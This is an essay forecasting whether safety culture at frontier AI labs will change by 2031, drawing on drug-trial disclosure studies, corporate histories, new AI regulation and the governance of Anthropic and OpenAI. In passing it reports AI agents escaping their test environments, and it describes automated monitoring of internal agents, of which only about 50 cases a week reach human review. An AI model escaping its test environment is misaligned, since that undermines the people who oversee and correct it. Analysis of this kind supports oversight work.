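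The most likely change is that labs will narrow or abandon their limits on military use. Anthropic's two limits are the ones to watch, especially if the full appeals court rules against it. Labs that accept more military work will probably also set up teams that have security clearances and never make their research public. They may have safety staff sign more formal approvals, as contractors do, but Boeing's experience suggests checking whether the managers who need a signature also control the signer's pay.

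## The case for pharmaceutical firms

A drug company can't sell a new drug until the government allows it, even if the government isn't a customer. American law has required companies since 1938 to show that a new drug is safe, and since 1962 to show that it works. The company that hopes to sell the drug usually designs the trials, pays for them and reports the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which judges the evidence.

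AI labs resemble drug companies in several ways. Both pay scientists to develop products that cost a great deal before they earn anything, and a bad product could harm many people before anyone noticed. Both also run most of the safety tests on their own products, and a bad result can delay a valuable launch. They therefore have reasons to publish bad results late, describe them favorably or not publish them at all.

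Pharmaceutical firms are also a useful reference class for forecasters because researchers have compared what medical journals published before and after outsiders changed the disclosure rules. Nobody has done this for the other classes.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Outsiders usually can't tell how many trials a company has left unpublished. The FDA can, because companies must register every trial they intend to use in an application, state in advance how they will analyze it, and submit the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about the same trials.

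| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive anyway | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

31% of the trials never appeared in a journal. A doctor who read all the articles would have thought 94% of trials had succeeded, while the FDA put the share at 51%. The articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full data did.

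Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Journals are harder to blame for the 11 trials in the fourth column, because the articles' authors chose to highlight a result other than the one the company had told the FDA it would measure. In nine of those articles, they left out the failed main result. They may have made these choices by guessing what editors would accept.

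The FDA knew about all 74 trials, but that did not stop the selective publication. A regulator may therefore see everything a company does without changing what the company tells the public.

### After the rules changed

The US government opened a public registry of clinical trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the next year registrations rose 73% in five months. A 2007 law required registration for many trials and led to a public database of basic results.

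Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of the 15 trials the FDA did not consider positive, journals reported seven accurately, or 47%. For the older drugs the figure was 4 of 37, or 11%. (The follow-up classifies one older trial differently from the original study.)

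A lab that made a similar move would show a marked change on the publication indicator. But the 15 unsuccessful trials involved only four drugs. Articles accurately reported 2 of the 10 trials for the two drugs approved in 2008 and 2011, and all 5 for the two approved in 2013. The improvement may therefore reflect the decisions of only a few companies.

The study's list of trials gives no registry number for eight of the 30 trials, and those eight include all six that were never published. The other 22 were all published in journals, although two unsuccessful ones appeared only in a joint article that presented them as a success. We would expect this pattern if registration makes a missing result conspicuous, but also if the unregistered trials were older, from a time when companies hid more results.

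Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major role, but they concede that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have had the same effect. The newer trials were also about three times as large, and a large trial may be harder to hide. Among the older drugs, though, the published and unpublished trials were about the same size. Fear of fines probably explains little, because the government had left uncollected more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law.

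### Heart trials with public money

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied scientists with less commercial interest in their results. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all with funding from a federal institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

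Researchers who register a trial must name in advance the outcome they will use to judge the treatment. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other measure of heart health improved significantly. If the researchers had been free to choose their outcome afterwards, they might have claimed success in almost half of these trials.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. Patients' ordinary care had improved, so new treatments had less room to improve outcomes, and the institute had become more involved in designing and running trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) also found that only 33 of 120 very large trials showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. That makes the 8% less surprising, but it does not explain why the earlier trials did so well.

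These studies suggest that outside rules change conduct most when they make people commit publicly, in advance, to what they will report. An AI lab could do the same by announcing which safety tests it will run on a model and what result would stop the release. Outsiders could then notice if a result was missing. Without such a commitment, they depend on insiders to tell them, as they did when Google DeepMind withheld papers.

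### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In a large trial published the following year, patients taking Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as patients taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't settle the question. In September 2004, a placebo-controlled Merck trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients on Vioxx. The trial's outside safety board recommended stopping it, and Merck withdrew the drug within days.

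In 2005 the editors of the New England Journal of Medicine said the article on the first trial had left out three heart attacks. Merck replied that they happened after a cut-off date chosen in advance, and that it had reported them to the FDA. It also stressed that its own trial had exposed the danger and that it had withdrawn the drug voluntarily. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most American lawsuits, without admitting fault.

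Even on Merck's account, approval before sale did not prevent the harm, because the clearest evidence came five years later. The safety board is a more useful precedent for AI labs because its members did not work for Merck and could see results while the trial was running. They could only recommend stopping, but Merck would have found it very hard to justify ignoring them.

### Genentech, a startup and a drug company

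Genentech belongs to two reference classes. Herbert Boyer, a university biochemist, and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded it in 1976, and it went public in 1980. The Swiss drug maker Roche bought a majority stake in 1990 and the remaining shares in 1999, then sold some back to the public. In 2009 Roche bought out the other shareholders for about $47 billion.

The Stanford researchers' method would have removed Genentech from the startup class in 1990, when it lost its independence, but a study of drug companies would have kept following it. The years after that are the useful ones for forecasting Google DeepMind, which also lost its independence to a larger company.

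Sally Smith Hughes's history *Genentech* (2011) describes the company's early culture. Boyer wanted its scientists to publish. Swanson worried about giving away secrets, but accepted publication as long as the company applied for patents first. This helped Genentech recruit academics who might otherwise have avoided industry. Its scientists continued to publish under Roche's majority ownership. After the 2009 purchase, Roche kept Genentech's research organization separate from its own, which suggests that Roche valued the culture but does not prove that the culture survived. Arthur Levinson, the scientist who had run Genentech since 1995, stepped down as chief executive that year, and the head of product development left.

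Genentech's stability under Roche suggests that an owner may leave a laboratory's habits alone if it thinks the products depend on them. But Genentech could be open because patents protected its drugs even after its scientists had published their work on them. AI training methods are harder to protect with patents, since a rival can use one without anyone outside noticing. Genentech is also famous because it succeeded, so its stability is probably not typical.

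### Rules without approval

The biggest weakness of this reference class is that no American or EU rule requires a lab to get approval before releasing a new model. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that critics compare this to letting drug companies sell their products without clearance. Bills in Congress would require evaluations before release, but none had become law by late November 2026, according to Tam's *United States*. Existing rules and promises are weaker.

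| Rule or promise | Position in December 2026 | Binding on labs? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with annual audits from 2028 | Yes |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026, taking effect in stages until 2029 | No, they regulate auditors |
| White House accord | First deadline 31 December 2026 | No |
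| Embedded evaluators | First agreements signed at Anthropic and OpenAI | Only through contracts |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Its power to fine the makers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate a model and restrict access to it, and that its fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers began, as Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports.

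The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In early November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that her officials had learned of some from the press. She said an investigation was possible. If the companies' answers stay confidential, the AI Office will know more than the public without changing what the companies publish, as was true of the FDA during the antidepressant years.

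Illinois will require large developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and protect employees who raise safety concerns. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

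California's September laws don't require any lab to be audited. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that, from 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law must register and meet strict rules on independence. Auditors can also apply for a higher, voluntary credential. A lab that hires an auditor may benefit if someone sues it, because a court can take the audit into account. Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered state officials to study stronger measures, including placing auditors inside the labs, with recommendations due by 16 November.

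The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, but it now has dates that a forecaster can check. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia agreed to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

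### Who controls the evaluators' reports

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work and already has a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. In October Anthropic also gave employee-level access to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the step but thought six people were too few to audit a frontier lab, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

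OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organizations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. If he is right and OpenAI doesn't widen the access later, it will have narrowed a demanding promise within about two months of making it.

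Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports.

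A right to approve reports would let a lab withhold unfavorable ones, as drug companies may have done with their failed antidepressant trials. Apollo's terms are better in this respect because they let Apollo tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions. Such a statement, like a trial registry, at least shows that something is missing.

AI evaluators also have weaker evidence than the FDA. Drug trials measure what happens to patients, but researchers told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that tests of AI models often fail to predict how the models will behave in real use. A law requiring models to pass these tests would give safety staff more power, but might not make the models much safer.

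### With and without binding review

The antidepressant record gives a low base rate for marked change across the industry, at most one five-year period in five. Between 1990 and 2014, only 2005 to 2009 looks like such a period, and the evidence is clear only for publication practices. That period coincided with new disclosure rules.

If there is no binding review before release, a reasonable estimate of the probability of cultural change at each frontier lab by the end of 2031 is 25%, with a defensible range of 10% to 45%. This estimate is above the base rate because the labs face new audits, incident reports and outside evaluators all at once. The most likely change is that evaluators will publish a kind of safety finding that labs have usually kept private.

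If a law forbade labs to release a frontier model until an outside body approved it, the estimate would rise to about 65%, with a range of 45% to 85%. The drug trials offer little direct support for this figure, because the companies needed approval throughout the period. The figure rests mainly on the fact that staff who prepare an application for approval can delay a release by refusing to sign it, much as missing safety evaluations stopped plutonium work at Los Alamos. Gaining this power would be enough to change one indicator at any lab where safety staff lack it today. A second indicator would change if the law also required labs to publish their test results, or if enough senior researchers left in protest at the delays.

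The higher estimate applies only if the law takes effect by about 2029, since a later law would leave too little time for habits to change. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois has urged the incoming Democratic Congress to require testing and monitoring of AI, but President Trump could veto such a bill until January 2029.

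## The case for reasoning from the labs themselves

Each of the five classes differs from the frontier labs in an important way, such as size, customers or regulation. A forecaster might therefore stop looking for a good match and instead ask what a lab's leaders want, what they believe and which rules bind them.

### Choosing a class to win an argument

Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, objected to people who name a reference class and then treat any further argument as a sign of bias. He accepted that past cases are the better guide for homework and shopping. In one experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who gave a date without planning expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so detailed planning made the forecasts worse.

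Yudkowsky thought reference classes work when forecasters have many past cases that resemble the new case as closely as they resemble one another. Forecasters of advanced AI have no such record. Hanson extrapolated from about four earlier jumps in growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky thought the origin of life was a closer match for self-improving AI. Whatever happened, he wrote, someone could say afterwards that it resembled their favorite precedent. He preferred to reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

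He also suspected that people often search for a reference class that supports a conclusion they have already reached. This would be easy to do with the AI labs, because accurate histories can be found to support opposite forecasts. Someone could choose Bell Labs if they expect Google to ruin DeepMind, or Genentech if they expect Google to leave it alone.

In a reply below Yudkowsky's essay, Hanson denied that he had tried to end the discussion. He saw inside and outside views as ends of a continuum, with inside views relying on less observable concepts and longer chains of inference. He had also warned that people usually defend an inside view by calling their case exceptional, as they did with internet companies during the dotcom boom. The claim that no reference class fits the AI labs is of the same kind, so it needs evidence that the labs are exceptional in ways that affect culture.

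Part of the dispute is about the term "outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo noted that people used it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, or dismissing an idea because it sounded weird. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He thought the other methods gained credibility from research that was about reference classes, and recommended that people drop the term and name the method they mean. One reviewer replied that the term marks a real distinction and that misuse is a poor reason to abandon it.

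Kokotajlo reserved "reference class" for large samples of closely similar cases and called looser comparisons analogies. By that standard, the estimates from Bell Labs, Los Alamos and Boeing are analogies, because each rests on one organization. The sample of Stanford startups is large enough for a reference class, but the startups don't closely resemble Anthropic. The base rates available to weigh against an inside view are therefore weaker evidence than the term "reference class" suggests.

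David Manheim, a forecaster with a strong record in prediction tournaments, doubted that there is ever a single outside view. In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), he asked how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un would live. Men in North Korea live to 68 on average. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. A better class might be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear program, but Kim is the only member. A demographer and a political scientist would choose different classes because they have different ideas about what might kill him.

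If so, a forecaster who starts from a base rate has already used an inside view to choose it. Manheim still recommended consulting several reference classes, and he expected that in difficult fields, combining a causal model with past cases would work better than using past cases alone.

### Features with little precedent

The AI labs are unusual in that their founders warn that the product could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay that co-founder Jack Clark helped write, says that AI systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. Nolan pointed out that the company was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. Clark has since reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 people at AI labs, including co-founders and chief scientists, asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated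 AI development.

Some weapons scientists gave similar warnings, but their work wasn't a product sold to millions of customers. Knowing that a lab's employees think AI could be catastrophic isn't enough to predict which way the lab will change, because they may want to slow down or to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

The product also does part of the organization's work, which has even less precedent. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company counts lines that reach production and can be attributed to Claude. This may understate Claude's share, because the tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. But a line count is weak evidence of who made the important decisions. Anthropic also says that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code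 per day as in 2024, and that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Anthropic has also estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work reached level 5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

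Both percentages come from Anthropic. *When AI Builds AI*, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had warned that evidence about automated AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. METR has since provided a partial outside check. After 11 weeks of work, it estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These findings are about the speed of progress, so they make the two percentages more believable but don't confirm either.

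METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

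### When fewer people do the work

In the five classes, much of an organization's culture depends on who works there, which is why hiring and departures mattered so much in the startups and at Los Alamos. AI that does the work could weaken this link.

Employees would lose bargaining power if a lab could carry on without them. Google let its Project Maven contract lapse after thousands of staff protested, but it might have been less accommodating if AI agents could have done their jobs. New recruits might also learn fewer of a lab's habits if they asked Claude questions instead of asking colleagues. One employee told Anthropic that work used to run on "a gift economy of small favors", and that each request to Claude is a lost chance to work with a colleague.

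Staff may also pass some of the habits on to the model. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, five to six for every employee. When no rule settles what an agent should do, its behavior depends on how the company trained it. A new model could change the behavior of thousands of agents in a day, while replacing thousands of employees takes years. Automated monitors check every action, but only about 50 high-priority cases a week reach a human reviewer, Mint reports.

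The remaining humans could also become more powerful. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, so reviewers can delay a release. But Claude checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code too, and if the company came to trust those checks enough to drop human review, the reviewers would lose that power.

Anthropic still needs people, though. Its headcount grew more than fivefold during the 21 months in which Claude took over most of the coding. Staff turnover is a useful indicator today, but it may be less useful by 2031.

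### A forecast in five steps

Suppose Anthropic has promised not to release a model until a certain safeguard works, and that keeping the promise could delay the release by at least three months. Will the company break, withdraw or narrow that promise by the end of 2031? An inside view can start from the facts that Anthropic's shares have traded on the NASDAQ since 19 November 2026 and that its rivals are close behind. Each probability below is a rough judgment that assumes the rows above it hold.

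| Assumption | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The delay would cost Anthropic a great deal | 90% | Customers can switch, and staff hold much of their wealth in its stock |
| A rival has a comparable model on sale within three months | 85% | Several labs sell broadly similar models |
| The promise comes due, so that keeping it requires the delay | 70% | Models are improving quickly |
| No law or verified agreement makes rivals wait too | 75% | Neither exists yet |
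| Anthropic's leaders then break, withdraw or narrow the promise | 60% | They think pausing alone achieves little |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives 24%, even though each step is more likely than not. The promise could also fail in other ways, for example under government pressure. If it had a 15% chance of failing in one of those ways when the five steps don't all happen, the total chance of failure would be about 35%.

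The last step is the hardest to judge. Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a pause by one lab would mainly change which lab leads. It has also dropped an earlier pledge to pause. But it withheld Mythos from the public, and it kept its limits on military use even though it lost access to the Pentagon as a result. The founders' voting control also protects them from shareholders who might object to a delay.

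On the fourth step, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump rejected new rules after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. A new president or a serious accident could change the government's position before 2031.

The third step may be closer than it looks. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its public report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a best estimate just below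 a twofold speedup and described a higher true figure as plausible.

The company may simply have been uncertain, and it did give METR the private version and let METR publish its disagreement. Still, the episode suggests a lab could avoid a burdensome promise by deciding that the conditions for it have not been met. Outsiders would find this much harder to notice than a lab openly withdrawing the promise.

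### How far to trust the chain

A plausible story is easy to believe too strongly, as Kahneman's curriculum team found. Even if the logic is sound, the answer here varies widely with the probabilities chosen. Lowering each of the five probabilities by ten percentage points cuts the product from 24% to 12%, and raising each by ten points increases it to 45%.

Knowing a lot about the labs doesn't prevent large errors either. Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's team didn't expect a substantial acceleration. Both underestimated the change, while Kahneman's team was too optimistic, so a forecaster can't correct for such errors by always adjusting in the same direction.

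The chain also depends on past cases at almost every step. We expect a listed company to care about a delay because we have seen how other listed companies behave. We expect leaders to quietly narrow a promise partly because AT&T's commitment to basic research faded without anyone withdrawing it. So the inside view still requires us to choose a reference class for each of these steps. That can be an advantage, because Bell Labs may be a good guide to how promises fade but a poor one to how quickly rivals catch up.

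A lab with one new feature can still resemble older companies in other ways. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but the company still pays employees in stock and pays the people who check its safety. Evidence from startups and from Boeing remains relevant to those arrangements.

The full forecast requires marked change on two of the four indicators. If Anthropic narrowed the promise, senior safety staff might well leave in protest, so a 60% chance of a second change seems fair. If it didn't, the chance of change on two of the other three indicators might be 25%. Together these figures give about 37% for Anthropic by the end of 2031, with a defensible range of 15% to 60%. That is close to the 45% from startups and the 30% from corporate laboratories, but the agreement adds little support because those histories influenced several of the inputs.

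In November, McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands against its scaling policy. If the company says it has crossed a threshold and then accepts a delay it could have avoided, the 60% in the last row of the table should fall.

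## Which features of an organization predict cultural change

Each reference class rests on a claim about which feature of an organization matters most. People who compare OpenAI to a startup think investors' money shapes its habits, while people who compare it to Lockheed Martin think a dominant customer would. The inside view of Anthropic also relied on such features, including the founders' votes and the closeness of rivals. People therefore disagree about reference classes partly because they disagree about which features have predicted cultural change in the past.

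A useful feature should pass three tests:

1. Within a class, organizations with the feature change more often, or less often, than organizations without it.
2. The effect has the same direction in other classes.
3. The organizations that the forecaster is comparing differ in this feature.

The last test is easy to overlook. If every lab faces the same law, we can't use it to predict which lab will change most, though it may still raise or lower the forecast for all of them.

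### Testing a class when data are plentiful

Economists have tested reference classes for sales growth, though nobody has run these tests on culture. In *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021) used records of 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019 to test how analysts should choose a company's peers. For each firm in each year, they collected earlier cases whose outcomes were known by then. They kept the cases closest to the firm on one characteristic, such as size or profit margin, and used the spread of those firms' later growth as the forecast. Then they checked where the firm's actual growth fell within that spread. If the peers are well chosen, a tenth of firms should land in the lowest tenth of their forecasts, half in the lower half, and so on.

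They tried 27 characteristics. The best was the past change in a firm's operating margin, the share of sales left after operating costs. When they forecast growth one year ahead, the proportions were off by an average of only 0.17 percentage points. Industry groups, which analysts typically use, did worst for forecasts one, three and five years ahead, and did better only at ten.

This is discouraging for anyone who wants to choose between reference classes defined by industry, such as "defense contractors" and "pharmaceutical firms". But the test only measures how well a class predicts the spread of outcomes. A class containing every firm might do that quite well and still be of little use for forecasting any one of them. Theising and colleagues also did not check whether the differences between characteristics were statistically significant. And they could score only firms that still had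 records at the end of the forecast period, or about 76% of firms after five years.

Forecasters of lab culture can't copy the method, because it required at least 20 past cases for every forecast and gave its best results with 30 years of records. They have to judge which features matter with much less evidence. A follow-up, *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024), matches firms on several characteristics at once, which makes close matches even harder to find.

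### Who controls the organization

Who controls a startup predicts whether it changes. Among the Stanford startups, firms still run by a founder were much more likely to have kept their original blueprint, and in Bernstein's study, going public had weaker effects when the chief executive also chaired the board.

The direction is less consistent in other cases. Genentech seems to have kept its habits under a new owner, and the Los Alamos contract change coincided with tighter federal oversight. Meta is the clearest exception. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of its votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, yet he pushed its original research laboratory aside. Founders with secure control can protect a culture, but can also change it quickly if they no longer want it.

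The labs differ more on this feature than on any other. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and employees | One per share on general matters, at most 49.9% in total |
| F | The founders' company, with a single share | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
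| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports. Its power has grown since the original design, in which it elected one director of five and would gain more seats over time, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would have to act through the directors it elects.

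The founders' 50.1% applies to everything else that shareholders vote on, including the election of the other directors. Each of the seven founders has one vote inside the company that holds the share, and a majority usually decides. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Four founders would therefore have to agree to force a change of direction, whereas Zuckerberg can act alone. The structure would also slow change after most of the founders have gone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace it all at once.

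The employee shares could matter most in a dispute. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) cites a report that these shares would break ties on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz thinks founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

OpenAI's history suggests how staff might use such power. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and that he returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who owned valuable equity. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they could not run the company without its staff and investors. Anthropic's general counsel told worried clients that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. But its employees now own stock worth hundreds of billions of dollars,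 which gives them a similar reason to resist a board that wants to slow down.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left the nonprofit Foundation in control and gave it a stronger financial incentive to seek growth. The Foundation now holds the same kind of stock as employees and investors. OpenAI says the Foundation will also receive significant additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Anthropic's trust has no financial stake of this kind because the stock it holds carries no economic rights. Fortune reported that Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 but lost its exclusive right to supply cloud computing.

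The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model, is the part of the deal most relevant to the four indicators. It remains a committee of the Foundation. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The overlap between the two boards weakens the committee's formal power over releases.

### Who pays, and how many customers there are

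A levy on telephone revenue funded Bell Labs and protected its research for decades. But that funding changed just after the Bell System broke up, which also changed the laboratory's owner and competition. A stock market listing also changes more than funding, because new investors get votes. Both examples are therefore weaker evidence about the effect of money alone than they seem.

Financial stakes and voting power are easier to separate at Anthropic. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion, but Anthropic's strategic partners mainly own Class N shares, which have no general vote. These partners may still have influence through the conditions on their funding. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more, and Nolan (2026) reports that $30 billion of this depends on Anthropic reaching milestones. A safety delay that put a milestone at risk could therefore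 cost Anthropic funding without Google needing a vote.

Anthropic's bills have the same effect. By November it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion was due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could survive a pause of several months, but it would still be paying for idle computers, and some of the money would go to competitors. The Los Angeles Times column lists commitments of $114.5 billion to Google and $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI.

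Customer concentration measures how much an organization would lose if one buyer left. Anthropic's five largest customers together supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none supplied more than 10%, so the largest supplied between 5% and 10%. By comparison, the US government accounts for nearly three quarters of Lockheed's revenue. Anthropic's income still isn't secure, because many of its customers can leave at any time.

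There is little evidence that depending on one customer changes an organization's culture. Every large defense contractor depends on the same government, so we can't compare contractors that have a dominant customer with contractors that don't. The AI labs offer a comparison for the future. If SpaceXAI and Anthropic receive the same military demand, SpaceXAI should be quicker to accept it, because its parent depends far more on government contracts.

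### How fast people enter and leave

It seems obvious that a company growing as fast as Anthropic will lose its culture. J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll questioned this with a computer model in *Keeping the Faith* (1991). Each simulated employee has a score for how closely he or she fits the culture that management wants. The scores then change through three processes:

1. **Hiring.** Newcomers arrive with scores that depend on who applies and how carefully the organization selects.
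2. **Socialization.** Managers and colleagues pull each person's score towards their own standards. Newcomers are easier to influence than people who have been there for years.
3. **Departure.** People leave at different rates, and those who fit badly are more likely to go.

Fast growth lowers the average score at first if newcomers fit less well than existing staff. But it also brings in many people who are still easy to influence, and those who fit worst soon leave. So the average can recover and settle at a high level even while the organization keeps growing.

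A simplified calculation with Anthropic's headcount shows how much selection and socialization matter. Suppose all 940 employees from the end of 2024 stayed and had a score of 0.9, and the other 4,360 joined by September 2026. The scores are invented.

| Newcomers' score on arrival | Average if they learn nothing | Average if they close half the gap to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

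With careful selection, the average barely falls even though more than four in five employees are new, so Anthropic's practice of rejecting talented people who don't fit its culture matters for the forecast.

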